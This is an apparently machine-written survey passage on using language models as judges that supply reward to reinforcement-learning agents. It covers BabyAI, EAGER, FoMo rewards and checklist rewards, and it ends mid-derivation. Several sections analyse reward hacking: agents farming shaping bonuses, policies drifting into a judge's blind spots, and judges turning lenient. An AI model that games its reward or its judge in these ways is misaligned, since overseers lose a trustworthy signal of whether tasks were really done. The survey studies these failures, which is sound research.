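# Using language models to judge trajectories as reward: auxiliary questions, goal prediction and knowledge of the environment

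## What it means to take reward from a model's judgement

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The reward usually comes from a formula that an engineer wrote, or from people who rate what the agent did. In the early 2020s, researchers began to try having a language model read a record of the agent's behaviour and judge it. The training program then turns that judgement into reward.

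### Basic terms

The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a web browser or a room with a robot in it. At each step it receives an observation, the part of the environment's state it can sense, and takes an action, which may change the state. The environment dynamics are the rules for how the state changes. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. For agents that operate a web browser, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write a trajectory as o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where o is an observation, a an action and r the agent's reasoning for that action.

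The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It is usually a neural network, and it is the thing that training changes: the agent makes many attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training aims to maximise the total reward of an attempt, with later reward counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. The discount makes a quick success worth more than a slow one.

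A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so it can write an answer to a question or score how likely a given sentence is in a given context. A vision-language model accepts images as well. *FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) uses a vision network to turn each image into a list of numbers, and a small connecting network to convert that list into a form that the language model can process alongside words. A model of either kind that labels trajectories is a judge, and its label is a verdict, which can be success or failure, a preference between two trajectories, or a score.

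### A gridworld example

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduces a set of small worlds made of square tiles, in which an agent receives an instruction in simple English and moves coloured balls, boxes and keys. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. It sees only a seven-by-seven square of tiles in the direction it faces.

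*EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) gives "put the red ball next to the blue box" as an example of an instruction for this world. We can illustrate it with a room of six by six tiles, where (2, 4) is the tile in the second column from the left and the fourth row from the top. The agent stands on (1, 4) and faces right. The red ball is on (3, 4), the blue box on (3, 2) and a green box on (3, 6). Two objects are "next to" each other if their tiles share an edge.

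| Step | Attempt that succeeds | Attempt that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move forward to (2, 4) | Move forward to (2, 4) |
| 2 | Pick up the red ball from (3, 4) | Pick up the red ball from (3, 4) |
| 3 | Turn left, to face up | Turn right, to face down |
| 4 | Move forward to (2, 3) | Move forward to (2, 5) |
| 5 | Drop the ball on (2, 2), beside the blue box | Drop the ball on (2, 6), beside the green box |

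The two attempts differ only in the action the agent chooses at step 3. BabyAI gives a reward only when the agent has completed the whole instruction. The reward is 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps taken and n_max the number allowed. With a limit of 50 steps, the successful attempt receives 0.91. The other attempt, if it ends there, receives 0, the same as an attempt in which the agent spins on the spot.

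This reward is sparse. Most trajectories earn zero, which gives the agent no information about what to change. With seven actions, there are 16,807 possible sequences of five, and only two leave the red ball beside the blue box. An agent acting at random would find one of them about once in 8,400 tries. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds smaller rewards along the way, such as 0.1 for picking up the red ball, so that the agent can start learning before its first success. But a careless bonus can encourage the wrong behaviour. With this one, the agent could pick up the ball and drop it again for all 50 steps and collect 2.5 in bonuses, far more than the 0.91 it would earn for doing as instructed.

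### Why rewards are hard to write and costly to collect

In a gridworld, a short program can check the tiles to determine whether the agent succeeded, and BabyAI includes such a verifier. This makes gridworlds useful for studying judges, because the correct label, the ground truth, is easy to obtain. Few tasks outside the laboratory can be checked this way. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes coffee, where nobody has a formula for whether the cup is good. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a negotiating agent whose user wants it to be "versatile", which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

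Even where an engineer can write a rule, it tends to miss cases. Lù and colleagues compared the hand-written success checks of several web benchmarks with human experts' labels, and the checks passed only 55.9% of the trajectories that the experts counted as successes. For example, an agent that finds a valid listing on a shopping site can fail a check written for a different listing. Hand-written rewards are also prone to reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward for behaviour the designer did not want, like the agent that keeps picking up the ball.

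People can recognise success without a formula, but training needs more labels than they can supply. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues found that a standard algorithm needed between 2.2 and 2.7 million attempts to reach 99% success at "put next to" instructions in a single room. At ten seconds per attempt, one person would need about 6,000 hours to label the lower number. Learning from demonstrations took between 245,000 and 323,000 examples, which is still a lot for such a simple task. The usual compromise is to train a separate model to predict reward from people's demonstrations or preferences, but *RF-Agent* (2026) notes that this also depends on large amounts of expert data and that the resulting reward is hard to interpret.

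Language models offered a way around this problem because they already contain much common knowledge about what people mean by an instruction. Researchers had previously used language to shape rewards by training a model to predict whether the actions in a trajectory matched a description. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review, credits Kwon and colleagues with the first study in which a large language model supplied the reward. Their prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, a text version of what happened in the attempt, and a question asking whether the outcome met the objective. A small program converted the answer to 1 or 0, which the learning algorithm used as the reward.

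One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. The agent had to learn which offers a particular user would reject, for instance any below 30%. Given a single example with a short explanation, the language model GPT-3 labelled the agent's choices accurately, while a conventional model trained on the same example did much worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by about 32% on average. The trained agents were about as accurate as the labels. This is encouraging, but the game lasts one step and the agent can only accept or reject, so it had little room to find odd behaviour that the judge would mislabel.

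Other work, such as *RF-Agent*, has the language model write the reward function as code. An engineer can read that code before training starts, but the code can only use quantities that the environment makes available, whereas a judge can work from a description or a picture of what happened.

### Three ways of asking

A judge can answer questions about parts of the goal. Carta and colleagues hide one word of the instruction at a time and ask the judge to fill it in from the trajectory. Each correct answer to one of these auxiliary questions adds to the reward. For the failed attempt in the table, a good judge would complete "put the [blank] ball next to the blue box" with "red", which matches the instruction, and "put the red ball next to the [blank] box" with "green", which does not. The agent would receive some reward for carrying the correct ball and none for the destination.

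In goal prediction, the judge reads the trajectory without being told the goal, and the reward depends on the probability it assigns to the true instruction. Lubana and colleagues use this method. After the successful attempt, "put the red ball next to the blue box" should be a probable instruction. After the failed one, the same sentence with "green" should be more probable, and the true instruction should have a lower probability, though probably still higher than that of "open the door".

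The most direct method is to give the model the instruction and ask whether the agent carried it out, true or false. A correct judge would answer true for the first attempt and false for the second. This method is the easiest to understand and check, but the reward is sparse, so the agent that delivered the right ball to the wrong box gets the same reward as the agent that did nothing.

### What a judge has to get right

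The model's judgement depends on three pieces of knowledge, however an engineer asks for it, and a model with only two of them can be wrong.

The judge must know what the observations show. BabyAI encodes each visible tile as three integers, for the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked. A language model needs this in another form, and *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces BabyAI-Text, a version of BabyAI that describes each observation in words. If the descriptions left out the colour of the boxes, the last observations of the two attempts would read much the same, and no judge could distinguish the attempts using those observations alone. The agent's narrow view also makes judging harder. At the end of the failed attempt the agent faces away from the blue box, so the final observation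 does not contain the box that the instruction names.

The judge also needs knowledge of the actions' effects. "Pick up" works only on an object directly in front of the agent. If the agent had tried it from its starting tile, with an empty tile ahead, nothing would have happened, and every later "drop" would have done nothing either. A judge that assumed each action worked as its name suggests would wrongly conclude that the ball had moved across the room.

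Finally, the judge must know what the instruction requires. If the agent in the first attempt skipped step 4 and dropped the ball, the ball would land on (2, 3), touching the blue box only at a corner. That is a failure under the rule of this world, although many people would call it "next to". An agent might also carry the blue box to the red ball. The final arrangement would look right, but the judge would need to know whether the instruction allows moving the box instead of the ball.

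These errors can produce the same verdict. A judge that accepts the failed attempt may have mistaken green for blue, lost track of where the ball went, or overlooked the word "blue" in the instruction, and each fault needs a different repair. *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (Li and Zhong, 2025) reports large differences between environments when models were asked whether single actions were the best available. DeepSeek R1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, was right almost every time in a gridworld with a key and a locked door, but 46% of the time when the task was lifting an object with a robot arm. Li and Zhong associate the decline with complex dynamics and with continuous states and actions. The robot test does not fully separate the two kinds of difficulty, because the model also had to read positions and movements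 as strings of numbers, and vision-language models that received a picture did better on this sort of task.

### Why reward is a harder use than grading

The same judge can grade finished agents or supply reward to an agent in training, but an error rate that is tolerable for grading can ruin training when the judge supplies the reward. Suppose a judge ignores the colour of boxes and accepts the red ball beside any box. Early in training, 1,000 attempts might include 10 that end beside the blue box, 10 that end beside the green one and 980 that achieve nothing. The judge classifies 990 correctly, an accuracy of 99%. When used for grading, it gives a success rate of 2% when the true rate is 1%, an error that can be measured on a sample and corrected.

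When the same judge is used as a source of reward, it gives the same reward for both boxes. Training then does not push the policy towards the blue box over the green one, and if the green box were a step nearer, discounting would make it earn slightly more. The policy could end up carrying the ball to the green box every time. The judge would then be wrong about every attempt, although it had not changed. Each of these verdicts is a false positive, a failure labelled as a success, and the kind of failure that a judge regularly accepts is its blind spot. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so failures in a blind spot that the policy reaches even occasionally can come to make up most of its attempts.

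*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which models were trained against a fixed, learned reward model. As training continued, the score from the reward model kept rising while the true reward eventually fell. People are open to the same effect, and Li also cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made human evaluators accept wrong answers more often.

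Li's own experiments suggest that a judge's errors can shift with the agent even when nobody is training against the judge. He gave fixed language-model judges the output of publicly released coding agents on 250 real software issues, and compared their verdicts with the results of each project's tests. The judges accepted failed work more often when it came from more capable agents. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent on the same issues, capability and false acceptance had an average rank correlation of 0.944, where 1 would be an exact match between the two orderings. The study is observational, tests this result on only one kind of task, and treats the projects' tests as correct, which they sometimes are not. Even so, it is evidence against assuming that a judge's error rate, measured on an untrained policy's weak attempts, will still hold after training.

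## Rewarding correct answers to questions about the goal

EAGER, the 2022 method by Carta and colleagues that hides words of the instruction, takes its main idea from research on text summaries. A metric called QuestEval generates questions from a document and tries to answer them from a summary of it. If the answers are right, the summary has kept the information. EAGER replaces the document with the instruction and the summary with the trajectory. A trajectory fits the instruction to the extent that someone who sees only the trajectory can fill in the hidden words.

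### How EAGER pays for answers

EAGER masks each noun and adjective, which ordinary language-processing software can find in any instruction. "Put the red ball next to the blue box" produces four questions, with "red", "ball", "blue" and "box" as the answers. Each training attempt then runs as follows:

1. The program puts the k questions on a list.
2. After every action, a neural network, the answerer, receives each question on the list together with all the observations and actions so far. It outputs a probability for every possible answer.
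3. If the most probable answer is the masked word, the agent earns a bonus of λ times that probability, where λ is a fixed factor. The program then removes the question from the list.
4. If the environment reports success at the end, the program subtracts the bonuses from the final reward. After a failure it leaves them in place.

Each question pays only once, so the agent cannot collect a bonus over and over by picking up the ball and dropping it again. The bonus depends on the answerer's confidence because Carta and colleagues want to favour simple trajectories, and they expect a roundabout one to be harder to interpret. Without the factor λ, the bonuses add up to a metric of how well a trajectory τ fits a goal g:

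m(g, τ) = Σₜ Σ_q p(â | q, τₜ) · 1[â is correct]

Here τₜ is the trajectory up to step t, q runs over the questions still on the list, and â is the most probable answer. The last term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the answerer outputs "red" and "ball" once the agent has picked up the red ball. If the agent then carries the ball to the green box, it keeps the bonuses for those two answers, because EAGER never rechecks an answered question.

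### The "no_answer" option

If the question-answering network always had to choose a word, it would often be right by luck. In a room whose only box is blue, for example, it could safely guess "blue" before the agent has moved. Carta and colleagues therefore add "no_answer" to the possible answers, and train the network to use it by pairing trajectories with questions from other instructions. In one example, the agent puts a red box next to a blue ball, and the question is "take the red [blank] next to the blue key". The agent moved a red box, but not to a blue key, so the correct answer is "no_answer" rather than "box".

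Mismatches between similar instructions are the hardest to spot, and they are also more likely to stay in the training data. Under Carta and colleagues' formula, a mismatched question has about a 10% chance of being kept if the two instructions share no words, and about a 42% chance if they share four.

The trajectories come from BabyAI's scripted bot, which produced 7,500 for each of four kinds of task. The bot moves efficiently, unlike an agent at the start of training, and an answerer trained only on efficient routes would return "no_answer" too often. Carta and colleagues therefore made the bot take random actions in about half of its attempts, on 10% to 80% of steps, and kept the attempts that still succeeded. Agents learned faster with an answerer trained on this wider range of behaviour.

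### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) introduced the safeguard that EAGER uses against harmful bonuses. ELLA rewards an agent for completing simple subtasks, such as "go to the red ball", that are relevant to the full instruction. One network detects when the agent has completed a subtask, and another learns which subtasks successful attempts have in common. A person must choose the type of subtask in advance, whereas EAGER gets its questions from the instruction.

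The safeguard has two parts. One is the subtraction at a successful end. If bₜ is the bonus paid at step t, the reward at the final step N changes from r_N to

r′_N = r_N − Σₜ γ^(t−N) bₜ

where the sum covers the earlier steps, and any bonus due at the final step cancels out. Suppose the agent in the successful attempt earns a bonus of 0.32 at step 2 and finishes at step 5. With γ = 0.99, the program subtracts 0.32 × 0.99⁻³, or about 0.33. The amount is slightly larger than the bonus because it comes three steps later, when discounting has reduced its weight. The attempt ends with exactly the total it would have had without bonuses, and a quick success still beats a slow one. Mirchandani and colleagues leave the bonuses of failed attempts alone, since subtracting them would return every failure to zero and remove the guidance that the bonuses were meant to give.

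The other part is a limit on λ, which keeps failures from earning more than successes. A failed attempt can collect at most λk, when the answerer gets all k questions right with full confidence. The least valuable success comes at the last permitted step, H, and is worth γ^H r_H after discounting. The bonus factor must therefore satisfy

λ < γ^H r_H / k

Carta and colleagues multiply BabyAI's rewards by 20, so a success at the last step earns r_H = 2. With γ = 0.99, H = 100 and k = 4, the limit is 0.366 × 2 / 4, or about 0.18. Together, the two parts make the shaping policy-invariant, meaning the policy that was best under the original reward remains best under the new one.

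In their experiments, however, Carta and colleagues used much larger bonuses. For the single-room "put next to" task, where H is 128, the formula gives a limit of 0.14, but they set λ to 2.4, assuming that a trained agent needs no more than 40 steps. A success at step 40 is worth about 9.6 after discounting, which is also the maximum total bonus for four questions at λ = 2.4. If the assumption holds, completing the task is still the best policy. But while an agent is still learning, a failed attempt with four good answers can earn far more than a success at step 128, which is worth 0.55. Mirchandani and colleagues also recommend loosening the limit in this way, since very small bonuses have little effect on learning.

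### Results in BabyAI

Carta and colleagues tested EAGER on four tasks: "put next to" in one room, "put next to" in two rooms, unlocking a door with a key of the same colour, and carrying out two instructions in a stated order. They trained four agents per task with different random seeds, and compared EAGER with ELLA, with learning without reward shaping, and with RIDE, a method that rewards actions for changing the environment. EAGER did better than ELLA on the "put next to" and unlocking tasks. It did clearly better than RIDE on every task except unlocking, where the difference was small.

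The evidence that EAGER outperforms ELLA on the unlocking task is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻³¹ suggests. EAGER's final average reward was 0.890 and ELLA's was 0.877. If the published standard deviations describe the variation between the four seeds, a test that counts each seed once gives a p-value of around 0.09.

On the two-instruction task, EAGER learned slowly at first because the agent's early trajectories were short and disorderly, and the answerer too often returned "no_answer" for them. It later overtook ELLA, mainly on instructions that contained a "put next to" step. EAGER had its questions from the start, while ELLA had to succeed at such instructions before it could learn which subtasks mattered.

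Carta and colleagues list 15,000 bot trajectories per task for ELLA and 7,500 noisy ones for EAGER, but the two figures count different things. Mirchandani and colleagues describe ELLA's 15,000 as positive and negative pairs for each subtask, each matching an instruction with a state in which it is or is not complete, whereas EAGER needs whole trajectories. EAGER's more certain advantage is that nobody has to define subtasks or label when they end.

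The answerer did not have to be very accurate. Agents learned at similar speeds with any answerer whose success rate on test questions exceeded 0.56. Removing "no_answer" slowed learning, as did replacing the confidence-weighted bonus with a fixed one. Carta and colleagues also trained an agent to imitate the bot on the single-room task, using the answerer's training data, but the agent completed no goals. The same data was enough to train a useful answerer, which supports the idea that recognising a behaviour takes fewer examples than producing it.

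### Does pre-training prevent reward hacking?

Carta and colleagues claim that training the answerer on successful trajectories "prevents reward hacking". They argue that if an agent completes fragments of a task without a meaningful trajectory, the answerer returns "no_answer" and the agent gets no reward. They inspected 100 trajectories in which the wording or the objects in the room would have allowed a guess, and the answerer never guessed right at the start. This rules out early guessing as a shortcut, but a policy can find other shortcuts during training.

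Their other experiments suggest that it was mainly the subtraction that kept the bonuses from harming the agent's policy. When they removed it and kept the same kind of answerer, the agent learned faster at first but then got stuck with a worse policy, which they attribute to the bonuses. Less accurate answerers caused a milder version of the problem. These answerers' success rate on the agent's trajectories rose for a while, as the bonuses drew the agent towards behaviour that led to correct answers, and fell again once the agent learned to earn the environment's reward.

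The agent may also have received some of the bonuses because the answerer guessed correctly by chance. In the single-room task, the answerer needed an average of 4.37 attempts to name the first colour, counting from its first output other than "no_answer". Trying BabyAI's six colours in random order would take an average of 3.5 attempts. EAGER doesn't penalise wrong answers, so the answerer can answer wrongly several times and still trigger the bonus.

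The training data also contains no failed trajectories, since even those in the mismatched pairs succeed at some task. It has no examples of an agent dropping the ball one tile short of the box, so it did not directly train the answerer to withhold an answer in that case.

EAGER could tolerate these faults because the environment still decided whether the agent had succeeded. That decision triggered the subtraction and supplied the reward that remained. If a fallible judge made the decision instead, an agent wrongly judged successful would earn the full final reward, and the guarantee would protect whichever policy the judge rated best. EAGER is therefore evidence that questions can speed up learning on tasks a program can already check. It is weak evidence about general language models, because the answerer was a transformer trained specifically on BabyAI trajectories to choose from a short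 list of words.

### Questions about a game manual

*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses general question-answering models to obtain reward from the instruction manuals of Atari games. One model extracts passages that answer questions such as "What is the objective of the game?" and "What happens when the player hit a <object>?", with the names of important objects filled in. A second, larger model, Macaw, receives these answers and a further question, such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" The program converts a yes into a reward of +5 and a no into −5.

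Macaw answers questions using the game's manual and never receives the trajectory. A simple rule registers a hit whenever an object's outline overlaps the player's, and the agent then receives the value that Macaw's answer gave to that object. For three of the four games, the rule used object positions from the game's memory. In Skiing, the system had to find the objects on the screen, and its errors led to wrong rewards. In one frame it merged the skier and a tree into a single object, so the agent received no penalty for the collision. In another it missed a flag beside the skier, so the agent received no reward.

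Wu and colleagues tested the method on versions of Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout that revealed the score only at the end. With the manual, a standard learning algorithm called A2C scored −5 in Tennis and 580 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with −23 and 452 without it. In Breakout, A2C averaged −4.5 with the method and 2.1 without it over three seeds, although Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Breakout has no negative scores, so the −4.5 may be a misprint. When the games gave their usual frequent rewards, the manual did not raise final scores, though Wu and colleagues report faster training.

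The fixed values also ignore context. In Ms. Pac-Man, touching a ghost is normally fatal, but after eating an energy pill the player can eat ghosts for points. A reward of −5 for every contact with a ghost discourages the player from eating ghosts as well as from running into dangerous ones. A judge that reads the trajectory could distinguish the two cases. It could also generate and answer its own questions before giving a verdict, as in the SELU system described in a later section.

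### Checklists and rubrics

By 2025, researchers were using language models to write the questions as well as answer them. A checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions about a piece of work, and a rubric is a set of criteria that may carry different weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines the reward as a weighted combination of criteria, so a conventional test of correctness is a rubric with one criterion. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics also help where such tests exist, for example by penalising faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that related work applies rubrics to models that handle images. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) propose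 rewarding agents using rubrics based on feedback from subject experts.

When an agent takes many steps, a single reward at the end does not show which steps helped. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, describes how researchers address this by adding rewards for individual steps, usually alongside one for the final result.

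*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that converses with users and calls software tools, with checklists as the only source of reward. GPT-5 read an existing conversation and wrote a checklist for each of the agent's turns, for about $0.10 per conversation. Each checklist item contains a question, conditions for passing and failing, a pointer to the evidence and a weight. In one example, a user has a budget of $500 for a van that costs more. The item checks whether the agent suggests cheaper options instead of going on to write the caption the user wanted, and it lists another item that the agent must satisfy first. Such dependencies let a checklist enforce an order, which EAGER's questions cannot do.

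At every step, a smaller language model judges which items the agent has satisfied. The agent receives an item's weight as reward the first time it satisfies that item, provided the items it depends on were already satisfied. Some items are mandatory, and the attempt ends early if the agent finishes a turn without satisfying them. The learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same conversation and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

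Zhang and colleagues compared assigning the reward to individual steps, to turns, and to the whole trajectory. Training with step-level reward progressed fastest at first but collapsed early and severely. Training with trajectory-level reward progressed more slowly but kept improving. They suggest that finer assignment lets errors from the judge and the simulated tools enter training more often. They therefore kept the detailed questions but added up the answers over the whole trajectory.

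They evaluated the final agent on three public benchmarks and compared it with an agent trained to imitate the same conversations. The scores are out of 100:

| Benchmark | Imitation | Checklist reward | The judge model acting as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

These results are stronger evidence than a rising reward during training, because the benchmarks are scored independently of the judge. The agent also outperformed its judge on two of the three benchmarks, so a model can teach a skill by checking another model's work even when it performs worse at the skill itself. A weakness of the method is that each checklist comes from a single reference conversation. An agent that takes a valid approach not used in the reference could fail an item, like the shopping agent in the previous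 section that found a different but acceptable listing.

### Combining the answers

The reliability of a checklist depends on how the program combines the answers. Suppose a task has five conditions, and a judge answers a question about each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. If the program accepts a trajectory only after five yeses, it accepts a true success with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. To accept a trajectory that fails one condition, the judge must make exactly one error, on that condition. The probability is 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 4%. Other rules give different results:

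| Rule | All conditions met | One failed | Two failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after five yeses | 77% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Accept after at least four yeses | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Pay the share of yeses (average reward) | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Requiring five yeses rejects almost a quarter of the successes, but allowing one "no" accepts most of the near misses, the attempts that fail one condition. When successes are rare, false positives can make up a large share of the accepted attempts even under the strict rule. If 1,000 attempts include 10 successes and 100 near misses, the program accepts about eight of the successes and four of the near misses, so a third of the accepted attempts are false positives.

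Rewarding the agent for the share of yeses gives it something to learn from before its first success, but can encourage it to give up on a difficult condition. A strategy that reliably meets four conditions and never the fifth would earn 0.77 on average, while one that meets all five 70% of the time and none otherwise would earn 0.68. The first strategy would earn more even though it never completes the task. The five-yes rule would strongly favour the second.

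In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem for language models that follow written instructions in a single reply. A single verdict on the whole reply is noisy. Averaging the answers to a checklist of K items, if their errors are independent, reduces the variance from noise to at most 1/(4K), but the partial credit biases the reward away from strict success. In their analysis, a checklist is better when the reduction in noise outweighs this bias. One version of their method gives a reward of 1 to a reply that passes every item, and otherwise a fraction β of the share of items passed. A small β limits the reward for incomplete work, much as the limit on λ does in EAGER.

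They also measured how accurate the answers were, using rules that could check each requirement exactly. When GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, judged one requirement at a time, it recognised 87% of the satisfied ones and 72% of the violated ones. When it judged whole replies, it recognised 48% of the good ones and 66% of the bad ones. Some of the apparent errors on whole replies occurred because the judge was stricter than the rules and could reject a reply for content they did not cover.

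The accuracy figures for single items are well below 95%. If errors were independent, a five-item checklist with this accuracy that required a yes on all five items would accept 51% of true successes and 16% of trajectories that fail one condition.

Training with the checklist reward raised scores on an instruction-following benchmark from 73.9% to 84.2%, compared with 80.8% when the same judge gave one verdict per reply. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0% for the checklist. Splitting a judgement into questions seems to help most when the judge is weak.

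The errors are unlikely to be independent. The same model usually answers every question from the same record of the trajectory, so one misreading can affect several answers. If the errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five answers reduces noise only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent answers. Asking the same model several times reduces random variation, but it does not correct a mistake the model makes every time.

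A tendency to answer yes across all the questions is especially harmful. Suppose the judge answers every question correctly for 95% of failed trajectories but answers yes to every question for the other 5%. Its accuracy on each violated condition is still 95%. If its errors were independent, a trajectory that fails all five conditions would pass about three times in ten million, but with this judge it passes one time in twenty. If a policy can learn to produce the trajectories that the judge wrongly approves, it can earn full reward without meeting any condition. Dash and colleagues saw an extreme case of over-approval when they used one network as both policy and judge. Training made its verdicts more lenient, and its benchmark score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

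Accurate answers cannot make up for a missing question. If the checklist omits a sixth condition of the task, a trajectory that fails only that condition passes the five-yes rule 77% of the time, as often as a true success. EAGER has gaps of this kind because it masks only nouns and adjectives, so no question has "before" or "after" as its answer. An agent that carries out two instructions in the wrong order could still earn every bonus. The next section covers scoring the probability of the whole instruction, which includes those words.

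Dash and colleagues measured how checklist quality affects agents' performance after training, using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge in every case. After 200 training steps, agents reached 75.1% with checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% with checklists written by the stronger model DeepSeek R1, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements.

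## Predicting the goal from the trajectory

EAGER hides one word at a time and leaves the rest of the instruction visible. FoMo rewards, the 2023 goal-prediction method by Lubana and colleagues, hides the whole instruction, and the language model has to predict all of it, starting with the first word. Nobody has to choose which words to ask about, so "before" and "after" contribute to the reward along with "red" and "box".

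### Scoring a whole instruction

A language model processes a sentence as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. The probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(I | τ) = Σₙ log P(iₙ | τ, i₁, …, iₙ₋₁)

Here I is the instruction, iₙ is its nth token and τ is the trajectory. The reward is this sum, the log-likelihood. It is zero if the model assigns every token a probability of 1 and negative otherwise, so a reward of −2 is better than one of −10.

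In the failed gridworld attempt, the agent leaves the red ball beside the green box. Suppose the model gives "put the red ball next to the" a probability of 0.5, then gives "green" 0.9 and "blue" 0.04 as the next word, and gives "box" a probability of 1 after either. The instruction with "green" scores log 0.45, or −0.8, and the true instruction, with "blue", scores log 0.02, or −3.9. The model can compute this score after every action, so the agent can get a reward before the attempt ends.

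The vision network in FoMo rewards has 300 million parameters and the language model has a billion. A small network called the interface connects them. It is a one-layer transformer that can combine information from earlier frames. The language model receives a prompt to infer the instruction, then the converted frames, then the word "Instruction:". Lubana and colleagues froze the vision network and the language model and trained only the interface, on about 270,000 attempts by an expert program with access to the simulator's internal state.

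They were concerned that the interface would find a shortcut. In their tasks, complicated instructions tend to need more actions, so it could guess the instruction from the length of the trajectory. They compared three ways of training it:

- Maximum likelihood raises the probability of the correct instruction given a successful trajectory.
- Contrastive training adds a failed trajectory of the same length, made by repeating one frame or by running the frames backwards. It raises the instruction's probability for the successful trajectory and lowers it for the failed one, up to a limit that keeps training stable.
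- Success detection uses similar pairs. It raises the instruction's probability for the successful trajectory, and also trains the system to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether a trajectory solves its instruction.

The reward is the log-likelihood of the instruction in all three cases.

### Tests on altered trajectories

The tests used VIMABench, a set of thirteen tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table. Its instructions mix words and pictures, and Lubana and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "blue-green polka-dotted flower". This was practical for seven tasks, with about 4,300 test trajectories each. They compared the instruction's score on the correct trajectory with its score on four altered versions: the frames in reverse, one frame repeated throughout, one frame swapped for a frame from another trajectory, and a different trajectory altogether. With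 contrastive training, the average scores for four of the tasks were:

| Task | Correct | Reversed | Frozen | One frame swapped | Different trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put all matching objects into a container | −1.52 | −77.28 | −44.30 | −25.49 | −49.51 |
| Put one object into a container | −6.55 | −32.30 | −19.33 | −19.21 | −34.81 |
| Move an object to two containers in order, then back | −9.71 | −9.83 | −10.08 | −43.20 | −94.69 |
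| Rotate an object by a given angle | −4.65 | −4.61 | −4.68 | −10.26 | −33.98 |

The reward clearly distinguishes the correct trajectory in the first two tasks. In the rotation task, the reversed trajectory scores slightly higher than the correct one, and a frozen picture scores almost the same. An agent trained on this reward would get almost no extra reward for rotating the object.

The task with two containers is also a problem. The object starts and ends in the same place, so only the frames in between show the order of the visits. Reversing the frames puts the visits in the wrong order but lowers the whole-instruction score by only 0.12. The order of events hardly affected the score here, even though the score includes the words for order.

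The wide margins in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because contrastive training used reversed and frozen trajectories as its examples of failure, and a policy may fail in other ways. Maximum likelihood used no failures in training, and its margins were much narrower. For putting one object into a container, the correct trajectory scored −4.56 and the reversed one −5.72. Swapping in a single foreign frame lowered the score to −15.21. A foreign frame usually shows different objects, so the score may have depended more on which objects were in view than on what happened to them.

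In a second set of tests, Lubana and colleagues kept the correct trajectory but changed the instruction to mention other object names, colours or patterns from the scene. For the task of putting one object into a container, again with contrastive training, the true instruction scored −6.53. The score fell to −10.47 with changed colours, −18.54 with changed names and −25.18 with changed patterns.

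Lubana and colleagues report that the true instruction scored highest on every task, but their figures contain exceptions. In the rotation task, the instruction with altered object names scored higher under two of the three training methods. In another task, the two instructions had identical scores under all three methods, probably because that task's instructions call each thing only an "object" of some colour and pattern, so there was no name to change.

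An altered instruction may also score low because it is a less common sentence, regardless of the trajectory. To rule this out, one would have to score the original and altered instructions without the trajectory and see how much of the difference remained.

Lubana and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, so their results are only about the scores. The paper on TOPReward, a robotics system covered in the next section, also tests instruction likelihood.

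### Why common instructions score higher

Bayes' rule splits the probability of a goal g, given a trajectory, into separate parts:

P(g | τ) = P(τ | g) · P(g) / P(τ)

P(τ | g) is the probability that an agent pursuing g would produce this trajectory. P(g), the prior, is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the trajectory. A language model's prior comes from its training text, where some requests are far more common than others. When we compare two goals for the same trajectory, P(τ) cancels:

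P(g₁ | τ) / P(g₂ | τ) = [P(τ | g₁) / P(τ | g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)]

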